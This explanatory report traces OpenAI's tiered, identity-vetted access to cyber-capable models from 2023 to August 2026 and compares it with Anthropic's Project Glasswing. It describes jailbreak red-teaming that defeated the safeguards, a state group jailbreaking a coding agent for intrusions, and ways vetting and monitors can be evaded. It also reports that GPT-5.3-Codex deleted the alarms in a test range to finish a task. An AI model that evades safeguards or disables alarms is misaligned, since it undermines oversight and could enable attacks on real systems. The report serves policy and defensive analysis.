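# OpenAI's August 2026 Daybreak expansion and the development of tiered access to cyber-capable models

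## Why cyber-capable models came to be restricted by user, 2023 to January 2026

Daybreak is OpenAI's cybersecurity program. On 10 August 2026, in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, OpenAI divided access to the program into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders a general-purpose model without its cybersecurity filters. Daybreak Red gives a narrower group GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to accept more exploit-development work. OpenAI checks who users are before giving them access to either tier.

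Many defenders had faced high refusal rates from the leading AI models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), because developers were trying to help them without also helping criminals. The problem predates Daybreak and starts with the kind of question that security work requires.

### The dual-use problem

A vulnerability is a software flaw that someone can use against the software's owner. A programmer might paste their code into a model and ask it to find the vulnerabilities so they can fix them before release. A thief who has copied the code might make the same request and use the same answer to plan an attack. A request that is equally useful to defenders and attackers is called dual-use. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) used nearly this example to explain why earlier restrictions had caused friction for people working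 in good faith.

The same ambiguity applies to exploits, which are code or procedures that use a flaw to make a system do what its owner did not allow. Attackers need exploits, but a software maker with a long queue of bug reports also wants to know which flaws an intruder could use. A proof of concept, a small exploit that only demonstrates a flaw, can show this. A flaw is called a zero-day if the software's maker does not yet know of it and so has no fix.

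Organizations also pay specialists to try to break into their systems, which is called a penetration test. A red team does something similar over a longer exercise, imitating a particular kind of adversary. (AI companies also use "red team" for people who try to defeat a model's safeguards.) A penetration test would be a crime without the owner's consent, and the text of a request cannot prove that the owner has consented.

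### Where a provider can put a restriction

A provider can build a restriction into the model, put it in separate software around the model, or apply it when deciding who gets access. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for rating dangerous capabilities and tying safeguards to the ratings, calls these robustness, usage monitoring and trust-based access.

OpenAI trained its coding models to refuse requests for malware. According to the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the safety report for a November 2025 model, the company wrote a detailed policy, generated artificial prompts, code snippets and computer setups to go with it, and trained an earlier model, codex-1, to refuse the riskiest requests without needlessly refusing ambiguous ones. On test cases from OpenAI's policy experts, codex-1 refused 98% of the time, and the later GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max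 refused every time. These scores don't show how often the models refused legitimate requests from defenders, because a model that refused all security questions would have scored just as well.

Such a refusal can be triggered by anything in the conversation, such as an openly criminal purpose or a request to steal passwords. But the model cannot confirm that the user owns the code or has a client's permission, and the user can lie about both. Users can also get past the refusal with clever wording, known as jailbreaking. Because the model learns the refusal in training, it applies equally to every user of that model. OpenAI eventually relaxed it for some users by training a second, more permissive version.

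A system-level safeguard is a filter or monitor separate from the model. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that when activity looks unsafe, it may block the output, send the prompt to a less capable model or escalate the case for enforcement. A monitor can detect patterns across conversations, such as one account probing many targets, and a provider can switch it off for one customer while leaving it on for the rest. But it can't verify consent any better than the model can. An authorized test and a real intrusion can look the same, so a filter strict enough to stop intruders will often stop authorized testers. Banned attackers can also return under new accounts.

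Checks on the user partly supply the missing fact. A provider can verify a person's identity, confirm their employer and ask for a signed statement that the work is authorized. This makes misuse traceable and gives the user something to lose. However, the provider still cannot tell from these checks what a verified user will do later, or whether a thief has taken over the account. Vetting users also does not protect against a model that does harm without a user's instruction, a risk for which OpenAI lists separate safeguards.

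### The High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and the April 2025 version was in force when the company began vetting users for cyber work. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It has two thresholds for cybersecurity.

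A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit the scale of cyber operations. It might do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating both the discovery and the exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. OpenAI must then meet a set security standard for its own systems. It must have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model, and safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its makers' intentions) before it uses the model widely inside the company. It also commits to contributing to better policies and tools for defense.

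The Critical threshold is much higher. A model reaches it if, with tools but without human intervention, it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and develop working exploits for them. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's obligations at this level begin during development, whether or not it plans a release, and it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 it had specified none and had no model at that level. It did not announce a revision until August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, after early evidence that a model called Astra might have reached the threshold.

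OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends a rating. The company's leadership makes the final decision and can act without the group.

An appendix contains the provision most important to Daybreak's later history. To show that malicious users will not cause severe harm with a High model, OpenAI may rely on robustness, monitoring or trust-based access, alone or together, as long as every plausible known route to that harm is covered. Well before any vetting program existed, the policy therefore allowed OpenAI to offer a model that would help with an attack, provided OpenAI could defend its choice of users.

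An early commentary on the 2025 revision, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. Its sharper criticism was that AI might multiply what human attackers can do well before it automates their work, and that the High definition could miss this because it uses the word "automating". It considered misuse through a provider's own service relatively low-stakes, since small abuses would probably come to light before large ones and the provider could withdraw the model.

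### From grants to tests, 2023 to November 2025

OpenAI first helped defenders by funding them. In 2023 it opened a $1 million Cybersecurity Grant Program, which offered money or usage credits in increments of $10,000. The company wanted AI to benefit defenders "first and most" and wanted ways to measure how good its models were at security work. It did not consider offensive projects, though Daybreak Red later allowed offensive work for approved users.

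By June 2024 the program had received more than 600 applications, according to OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024). One grant went to a Berkeley laboratory working on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Another went to a Boston University team trying to make models better at finding and fixing flaws in code. OpenAI also gave many security workers free ChatGPT Plus subscriptions. OpenAI chose who received this support, but the support did not include a model with looser restrictions.

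Meanwhile, OpenAI made its tests harder. Its basic test was capture-the-flag, in which the player must exploit a flaw in a controlled environment to recover a hidden piece of text, with challenges at high-school, collegiate and professional levels. In April 2025 it added Cyber Range, in which a model has to carry out a complete operation across an emulated network, and in July it dropped capture-the-flag tasks that had become trivial. Scores then jumped. The table compares GPT-5 with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released three months later, on OpenAI's own tests and on those of Irregular, an outside security-testing company.

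| Test | Tester | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | OpenAI | 27% | 76% |
| Cyber Range scenarios with results for both models | OpenAI | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Easy challenges | Irregular | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Medium challenges | Irregular | 11 of 17 | 9 of 17 |
| Hard challenges | Irregular | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

OpenAI's and Irregular's findings differ so much that they seem to describe different models. Compaction, a technique that lets the model condense its earlier work and continue past the limit of text it can handle at once, probably explains much of the difference. Security tasks involve trying many paths and reading long logs, and OpenAI credited compaction with much of the gain. Irregular did not make full use of it and had little time to experiment. The rise from 27% to 76% therefore reflects the ability to work for longer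 at least as much as deeper skill, though that ability is also useful to an attacker. OpenAI also scored the model generously, counting success over twelve attempts at each challenge, so 76% is not the chance that any one attempt works.

OpenAI did not rate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max High. It reasoned that an attacker working at scale needs consistency, because occasional mistakes give an intrusion away, and that the model was not consistent enough at finding flaws in web applications. The model also failed the hardest Cyber Range scenario, even though Cyber Range had no active defenders. OpenAI added that excelling on all its tests would be necessary for a High rating but not sufficient. *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*, a commentary on the release, objected that a model which excels at every available test ought to count as High, and that a developer who disagrees should find a harder test. The objection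 to the rule is fair, though GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not excelled at every test. The Safety Advisory Group also asked for harder tests, as well as faster work on safeguards.

OpenAI also acknowledged in the system card that technical mitigations alone might not be enough, because defensive and offensive behavior in cybersecurity often look very similar.

According to Just Security, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic concluded in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had jailbroken its coding agent, Claude Code, and used it against roughly thirty targets, automating 80 to 90% of the operation. A capable and patient user had been able to get past the model's trained refusals.

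### Differential access and the turn to vetting

On 10 December 2025 OpenAI said it was now planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High. Models could work alone for longer, which made brute-force attacks more practical, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Allan Liska, an analyst at the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, told SC Media he agreed that AI capabilities were growing but warned against overhyping them.

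The December announcement also gave a new description of the High threshold. A model would qualify if it could develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. Assistance is a lower bar than automation, so the new wording partly answered the objection that the 2025 text overlooked human attackers aided by a powerful model, but it left OpenAI with two descriptions of the same threshold.

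Alongside stronger monitoring and outside red-teaming, OpenAI promised a trusted access program that would give qualifying defenders "tiered access to enhanced capabilities". It had not yet decided which capabilities to offer everyone and which to reserve, and it planned a council of experienced practitioners to advise on that decision. It also cautioned that vetted access would not be enough on its own.

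Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) recall in *Beyond Glasswing* that they coined the term "differential access" for this approach in a May 2025 report, while working at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The term means shaping access to AI to increase defenders' advantage over attackers. For weak capabilities, that can mean promoting a tool to everybody. For stronger ones, a developer can manage access by tiers. The makers of widely used software might get a model with few safeguards, smaller security firms might get help with proofs of concept but not with planning an attack on a named target, and the public would keep the ordinary restrictions. For the most dangerous capabilities, the developer would deny access by default, with exceptions for a handful of defenders.

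The argument for managing access is that it gives defenders time to fix some flaws before attackers get comparable models. They need a head start because AI finds flaws faster than people can test and distribute repairs. Ee and Kraprayoon put the usual lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, at about eight months. That head start helps only if defenders can act on it, and a hospital or water utility with hardly any security staff may gain little from access.

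Restricting a model also delays its benefits, makes the developer's claims about it harder to check, and favors organizations that are already well equipped. Close monitoring of vetted users conflicts with their duty to protect clients' secrets. A developer that does its own vetting may end up judging its competitors; an independent body could accredit experts instead. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt later called the company programs important but limited in scope and wanted the US government to lead.

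When OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex in December 2025, it was already running its own pilot of invite-only access to more permissive models for vetted professionals. It still rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High for cybersecurity. The next release in the series, GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

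## February to April 2026: the first vetted-access program and GPT-5.4-Cyber

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and opened Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC), a pilot program that relaxed cybersecurity restrictions for users who proved their identity. *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) described the controls on the release as unusually tight. Paying ChatGPT users could use the model for ordinary programming, but OpenAI held back full access through its API, the interface that lets a developer's software call a model automatically and in bulk.

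### Why OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High

OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding flaws worth exploiting, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to expand the attack or avoid discovery. It tested the first skill with capture-the-flag challenges, the second with Cyber Range, and the third with CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications. On CVE-Bench, it measured the model's average success rate on a single attempt. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass its thresholds on all three tests.

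GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of the 15 Cyber Range scenarios, against 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex, though a scenario counted as solved if the model succeeded once in sixteen attempts. On CVE-Bench it scored 90% against 87%, a small difference, on only 34 challenges, to separate a model that was consistent enough for a High rating from one that was not. Irregular, the outside tester, found a clear gain in simulated network attacks (86% against 68%) and none in vulnerability research. GPT-5.3-Codex also failed every task in a harder Irregular benchmark that requires planning a multi-stage attack.

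OpenAI therefore said only that it could not rule out High capability, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the model "hits 'high' for cybersecurity". OpenAI had other reasons for caution. According to its *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), this was the first model the company had directly trained to find software vulnerabilities. In one Cyber Range scenario, the model set off too many alarms to finish the task, then found a key that the testers had accidentally left exposed, deleted the alarms and finished.

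### What an ordinary user met

OpenAI sorted security requests into three classes. Low-risk dual-use requests have a legitimate or educational purpose but could support an attack. High-risk dual-use requests involve complex exploitation, automated vulnerability research or scanning on a large scale. The third class is harmful actions that go beyond dual use, such as stealing passwords or data from someone else's systems.

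OpenAI first trained GPT-5.3-Codex to answer low-risk requests in full and refuse harmful ones. For high-risk requests, the model was trained to give the most helpful answer it could without the riskiest information, which OpenAI calls a safe completion. A fast classifier then checked whether the conversation concerned cybersecurity. If it did, a second model read and classified the prompts, the answers and the commands that GPT-5.3-Codex was running. OpenAI's systems could reroute suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, a less capable model.

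The systems also kept a running count of each account's risky activity. OpenAI could warn users, remove their access to the cyber capabilities or ban them, and human reviewers looked at certain high-risk cases. But logged-in users had the capabilities by default. OpenAI required proof of identity only from people who used the high-risk functions often and wanted to keep them, so in February most users faced the identity check only after their own activity triggered it.

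On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI found that the second monitor caught 78% of the user prompts it should have caught, but only 37% of the prompts it flagged deserved a flag. For the model's answers, the figures were 89% and 24%. OpenAI had chosen to accept more false alarms in order to catch more. Error rates would be different in everyday use because the test set was full of borderline cases, but defenders do send borderline requests.

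Determined attackers could still bypass the safeguards. OpenAI's red-teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, and found six complete ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took about ten hours to build one that succeeded on 78% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI argued that such jailbreaks took a lot of effort and that account monitoring would catch people who used them.

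### What verification changed

For individuals who passed an automated identity check, the safeguards interfered less with their security work. Enterprises could request the same access for a whole team through an OpenAI representative, as Help Net Security later explained in *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Researchers who needed a still more capable or permissive model could express interest in an invite-only program that OpenAI ran with a limited set of organizations.

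TAC covered penetration testing, red teaming, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, reverse-engineering malware, and researching ways to evade detection. Members were still not allowed to steal data, make or deploy malware, or test systems without permission. OpenAI kept monitoring them and could remove access from those who often asked for harmful actions.

OpenAI also committed $10 million in API credits, ten times the amount of its 2023 grant program, for teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names the first recipients: Socket and Semgrep, which work on software supply-chain security, and Calif and Trail of Bits, which research vulnerabilities.

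OpenAI listed ways its vetting could fail. A bad actor might pass the check, the company that verified identities might make an error, or a banned user might return under a new name. An attacker might also divide a campaign into small steps that each looked low-risk, a problem OpenAI called under-studied. Vetting does not address this problem because low-risk requests did not require it.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

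Two months later OpenAI's competitor Anthropic chose much narrower access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that the company did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks it had found thousands of serious zero-days, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

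Anthropic gave three examples. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. In the third, the model combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. Maintainers had already fixed all of these flaws, so outsiders could examine them.

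For many of the other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the details. The company can use the hash to prove later that it had a description of the flaw in April, but readers could not use it to judge how serious the flaw was. Some security experts told Axios that many flaws found by AI tools are neither new nor easy to exploit. The three published examples are strong evidence against dismissing Mythos Preview on those grounds, though Anthropic chose which examples to publish.

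Anthropic shared the model through a consortium called Project Glasswing, which had eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the Linux Foundation. In addition to these partners, Anthropic admitted more than 40 organizations that build or maintain critical software (Fortune, 2026). Press reports often gave only the second figure.

Members used Mythos Preview to search their own software and open-source code for flaws. They agreed to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. The company offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which members would pay, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Open-source maintainers could apply for access through a separate program.

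A closed consortium gives the model to the organizations whose repairs can protect the most people. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a hospital outside Glasswing gets the fix in an update. The developer also has only about fifty organizations to monitor. But the hospital cannot use the model on its own software or badly configured network, and it has to wait for members to finish their work. Anthropic presented the arrangement as temporary while it built safeguards to block the model's most dangerous outputs.

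By 2 June the consortium's members had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organizations. In October Anthropic moved the members into the most specialized tier of a program much like OpenAI's, with three tiers and applications open to security professionals.

### The April expansion and GPT-5.4-Cyber

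On 14 April, a week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI published its own plan, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). The company said it was expanding TAC to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams responsible for critical software. It also added higher tiers for members willing to do more to show they worked in cyber defense. The highest tiers included access to a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber.

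For ordinary TAC members, OpenAI relaxed the safeguards around its existing models, but it made GPT-5.4-Cyber by further training GPT-5.4, which it also rated High, to refuse fewer legitimate security requests. OpenAI described such a variant as "cyber-permissive". It needed a second model for the users it trusted more because trained refusals apply to every user of a model.

OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber the ability to reverse engineer binaries, which means working out what a compiled program does from its machine instructions. Software companies usually sell programs in this form and keep the readable source code to themselves. Analysts need to reverse engineer suspicious files because criminals do not supply the source code for their malware. A company might also want to check a product it has bought, though the same skill could also help an attacker look for flaws in that product.

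The post contained no test results for GPT-5.4-Cyber, so it did not show how many more requests the model accepted than GPT-5.4, how much better it was at security work, or how often it would help with something plainly harmful. OpenAI did give the model to the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to test its capabilities and safeguards.

The large numbers in the announcement applied to TAC as a whole. OpenAI initially offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model built specifically for defensive cybersecurity* put this first group at a few hundred users.

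### Why OpenAI wanted to see how members used the models

OpenAI warned that permissive models might come with limits on zero data retention. Many businesses want this arrangement for confidential work because OpenAI does not keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. OpenAI also warned about customers who reach its models through another company's platform, because it may know less about the user, the purpose of the request and the system the model is working on.

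These limits follow from how the program works. When OpenAI approves a member, it agrees in advance to allow requests that its filters might otherwise stop, so it has to notice later if the member is dishonest or someone steals the account. To catch one account probing many targets, it has to look at the requests together. As OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) later explained, the safety systems that worked with zero retention had judged each interaction separately. Without a record of past requests, OpenAI would depend much more heavily on its initial check of the member.

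Defenders, however, have to protect their clients' secrets. A penetration tester's conversation with a model may list a client's unfixed security flaws, which would be valuable to anyone who broke into OpenAI's systems.

OpenAI did not ban the combination outright. By June, the program's help page, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, described data retention as a separate matter from TAC approval. Anthropic went further with two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and required business customers to accept 30 days of retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). In August OpenAI previewed another approach, Private Safety Processing. Automated systems would look for patterns across a customer's conversations and send OpenAI a short signal about the type of risk, but OpenAI's staff would not see the conversations.

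### Who decides who may defend

OpenAI gave three principles for the expansion: to make defensive tools as widely available as it could while preventing misuse, to release them gradually and learn from their use, and to support the wider community of defenders with grants and free tools. The first principle depended on the claim that the danger of a cyber capability comes from the user and the level of access as well as from the model. If that is right, restricting everyone equally will obstruct many harmless people in order to stop a few dangerous ones.

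OpenAI concluded from this that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to use objective criteria, such as the identity checks that banks make on new customers, and to automate them over time. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The remark was an obvious contrast with Glasswing.

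The claim about risk is sound, but OpenAI needs to know more about users than an identity check can establish. In the self-service process, applicants submit a photo of a government-issued ID, which a company called Persona processes. This can establish an applicant's name, but not their intentions or their right to test a particular server.

OpenAI relied on customers' promises that they had permission to test a target. Under its terms for organizations, as they stood in August 2026, each customer guaranteed that its application was accurate and agreed to use the models only for authorized work. The customer was responsible for everything its staff did with the approved accounts. If misuse led to third-party claims, the customer had to cover OpenAI's costs, without the usual limit on the customer's liability. The terms did not provide for OpenAI to confirm who owned a target. *Cybersecurity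 checks*, OpenAI's later developer guide, told customers to check each sensitive action against the approved scope themselves.

Such promises have some force with a security company, which has a reputation and money to lose and will probably supervise its own staff. A criminal using a stolen identity has much less to lose. The contract therefore works best on the applicants who were least likely to cause trouble, and OpenAI needs its monitoring for the rest. OpenAI acknowledges in its current application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that vetting is "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

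OpenAI's promise not to decide centrally who gets access fits the lower tier, where anyone can start an identity check without knowing somebody at OpenAI. It fits GPT-5.4-Cyber less well, because OpenAI chose which kinds of applicant went first and reviewed their requests. Its June help page listed an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem" among the criteria, which is a judgment about who would be most useful. OpenAI may have good reason to make that judgment, since a few well-placed defenders can protect many others, which is also the reasoning behind Glasswing.

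The two companies' early supporters also overlapped. Two days after the expansion, OpenAI named 17 organizations that had signed up to support TAC. Five of them were also Glasswing launch partners: Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Eight of the 17 were banks or investment firms.

### How the press and practitioners responded in April

Reporters disagreed about whether OpenAI was opening access or closing it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026) called the rollout broader than Anthropic's and described a wider move from blanket restrictions to identity checks. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Debuts GPT-5.4-Cyber, a Locked-Down AI Model for Cyber Defense*, wrote that the gate "just got tighter". Both descriptions are fair, because OpenAI was admitting many more people to TAC while keeping its most permissive model for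 a small group.

In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, a short note with the same title as OpenAI's post, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) found the announcement "difficult to follow". He had missed the February launch of TAC. He noted that OpenAI wrote at length about democratizing access and its years of security work without mentioning Anthropic, and that anyone who wanted the best tools still had to fill in a separate Google form. To him this did not feel very different from Glasswing. He was right about the top tier, but Glasswing had no equivalent of the self-service check below it.

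Ronald Lewis, head of cybersecurity governance at the software-security company Black Duck, saw a larger difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. In SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026), he compared OpenAI's program to the sale of forensic tools, which vendors restrict to qualified professionals under contract. He thought Anthropic relied more on the model's own restraint and less on controlling individual users. That is hard to reconcile with Glasswing, where Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because its safeguards were not ready.

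Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, considered identity checks reasonable but said they fail when the attacker is an AI agent already inside a network with valid credentials. His example is more about defending a company's network than about admission to TAC, but a stolen TAC account would raise the same problem.

Other practitioners doubted that access was the main obstacle. Marcus Fowler of Darktrace Federal welcomed the expansion, but said most organizations struggle to develop, test and install repairs after they learn of a flaw. Trey Ford of Bugcrowd, a company that connects businesses with outside security researchers, said security chiefs should ask whether their programs can act on what the models find, rather than which model they can get. OpenAI said Codex Security, its tool for finding and repairing flaws, had contributed to fixes for more than 3,000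 serious vulnerabilities. That shows AI can help with repairs as well as discovery, but the figure does not include the number of known flaws that were still unrepaired.

US government agencies could not yet use GPT-5.4-Cyber for their own defense, although one had access for testing. OpenAI told reporters it was discussing access with them. On 30 April it promised to extend TAC to governments "at every level", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*. A week later, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of the next specialized model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

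## May and June 2026: three access levels and the launch of Daybreak

On 7 May, OpenAI published a three-level access scheme built around GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model it had released two weeks earlier. GPT-5.5-Cyber was the top level.

| Access level | What changed | Intended users and work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 by default | Standard safeguards | Anyone, for general work and programming |
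| GPT-5.5 with TAC | Fewer blocks from OpenAI's filters | Verified defenders, for reviewing code, ranking reported flaws, analyzing malware and checking repairs |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, in limited preview | The most permissive behavior, with stronger verification and account controls | Defenders of critical infrastructure, for authorized red teaming, penetration testing and controlled tests of exploits |

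The first two levels used the same model behind different filters. GPT-5.5-Cyber was a separate version with its own training.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model could continue vulnerability research for days and found credible flaws in well-defended software, including browsers. The model did not turn any of these flaws into a complete working exploit without help, which OpenAI treated as evidence that it was below the Critical level.

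TAC membership mattered more than it had in February because, with GPT-5.5, OpenAI blocked everyone outside the program from large-scale vulnerability research by AI agents and from developing exploits that chain several flaws together. Advisors from its Cyber Frontier Risk Council had told OpenAI that much authorized research should stay generally available if it concerned the user's own software, open-source code or a laboratory setup, and produced only defensive results. They thought some advanced work was too sensitive for the public but important for verified defenders.

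### Where OpenAI drew the lines

OpenAI illustrated the levels with two requests. In the first, a user named a published flaw in widely used web software and asked for a documented proof of concept to check that a repair had worked. At the default level, either a filter flagged the conversation and directed the user to TAC, or GPT-5.5 declined to write the exploit and offered safer help, such as a tool for finding affected versions. With TAC, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit, a deliberately vulnerable program to try it on, and instructions.

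The user then asked each model to test the exploit on a live system, identified only by a domain name. GPT-5.5 with TAC declined and offered to help check whether the user's own systems were exposed. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote an automated process for attacking the target, though the successful attack it reported was on the local test program.

The first line therefore separated discussing a flaw from writing an exploit for it, and the second separated writing the exploit from using it against somebody's running system. Neither request contained evidence that the system's owner had agreed, so the safety of GPT-5.5-Cyber's answer depended on OpenAI's earlier checks on the user.

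The second line was also easier to get around. A dishonest TAC member could take the exploit that GPT-5.5 had written and run it by hand against another person's server. OpenAI withheld the automation and some convenience by declining the live test, but the member already had the exploit, which was the most sensitive part. OpenAI later moved the line in its documentation. Its June help page listed exploit development among the uses of GPT-5.5-Cyber, although GPT-5.5 with TAC had written an exploit in the May example.

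There is good evidence that OpenAI's default filters stopped GPT-5.5 from producing exploits in response to ordinary requests. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) introduced a benchmark that tests whether an agent can turn a known flaw into a working exploit in a controlled environment. The team came mostly from universities, with some members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the default filters on, GPT-5.5 completed no exploits. The filters stopped it before it used any tool in 88% of cases, and in the rest it never got beyond looking around. With trusted access, the same model succeeded on 120 of 898 tasks.

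The researchers used standard prompts for this test and did not try to trick the filters. They also pointed out that trusted access removes only the filters, so a model may still refuse because of its training. GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the tasks for safety reasons even with trusted access.

### More permission, the same skill

OpenAI said it had trained the GPT-5.5-Cyber preview mainly to be more permissive on security tasks, not significantly more capable than GPT-5.5, and warned that it would not beat GPT-5.5 on every test. It recommended GPT-5.5 with TAC for most defenders and suggested GPT-5.5-Cyber only when that setup still refused authorized work.

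At this stage, the top level gave approved users a model that refused fewer requests but had roughly the same skills as GPT-5.5. The safeguards on the public model were therefore very important, because someone who got past them could get about as much help as a vetted user of GPT-5.5-Cyber.

A thief could also get that help by taking over a vetted user's account. From 1 June, OpenAI required individual TAC members who used its most capable and permissive models to turn on Advanced Account Security, which made them sign in with a physical security key or a passkey, a cryptographic credential stored on a device. Both are "phishing-resistant" because they work only with the genuine site and a fake login page cannot capture them for reuse. Organizations could instead attest that their own single sign-on system had equivalent protection, as OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* explains.

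The rule did not protect against a member who was dishonest from the start. OpenAI later tightened it by requiring hardware passkeys for its most advanced cyber models from 1 September, according to Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*.

### What the UK AI Security Institute found

On 30 April the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own evaluation of GPT-5.5, covering the model's skill and the strength of its safeguards.

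AISI used 95 capture-the-flag tasks at four levels of difficulty. On the hardest level, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time, compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were about equally good at these tasks. GPT-5.5's lead was within the margin of error, and Mythos Preview was ahead in other runs, scoring 73% in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* against 66.7% for GPT-5.5 in AISI's tests before the release.

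A real intrusion requires many such skills in sequence. To test whether a model can combine them, AISI had built a simulated attack called "The Last Ones", set in a company network of about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The model starts with network access but no passwords. It must find weaknesses, steal login details, move from one machine to another and finally reach a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

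Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), AISI recorded how many of the 32 steps the model completed, but told the model only whether it had finished the whole task. The best models were still improving when they reached the token limit, so a lower limit would have made them look weaker than they were.

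GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Only Mythos Preview had done so before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's system card, however, reported one success in ten for GPT-5.5 in tests before release, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported three for GPT-5.5 and six for a newer version of Mythos Preview. Ten attempts are too few to read much into a difference of one or two. In every count, GPT-5.5 carried out the entire attack by itself at least once, which GPT-5.4 had not managed.

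The network was an easy target because it had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI concluded that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack small, poorly protected business networks once someone had gained access to them. GPT-5.5 failed AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the office-computing part before reaching the industrial equipment.

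AISI's findings on the safeguards were more worrying, because the access scheme relied on them. In six hours, its experts developed a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-turn agentic tasks. In February, AISI had taken about ten hours to develop a less successful jailbreak of GPT-5.3-Codex. The tests were not identical, so the results do not prove that the safeguards had weakened, but they show no sign of improvement.

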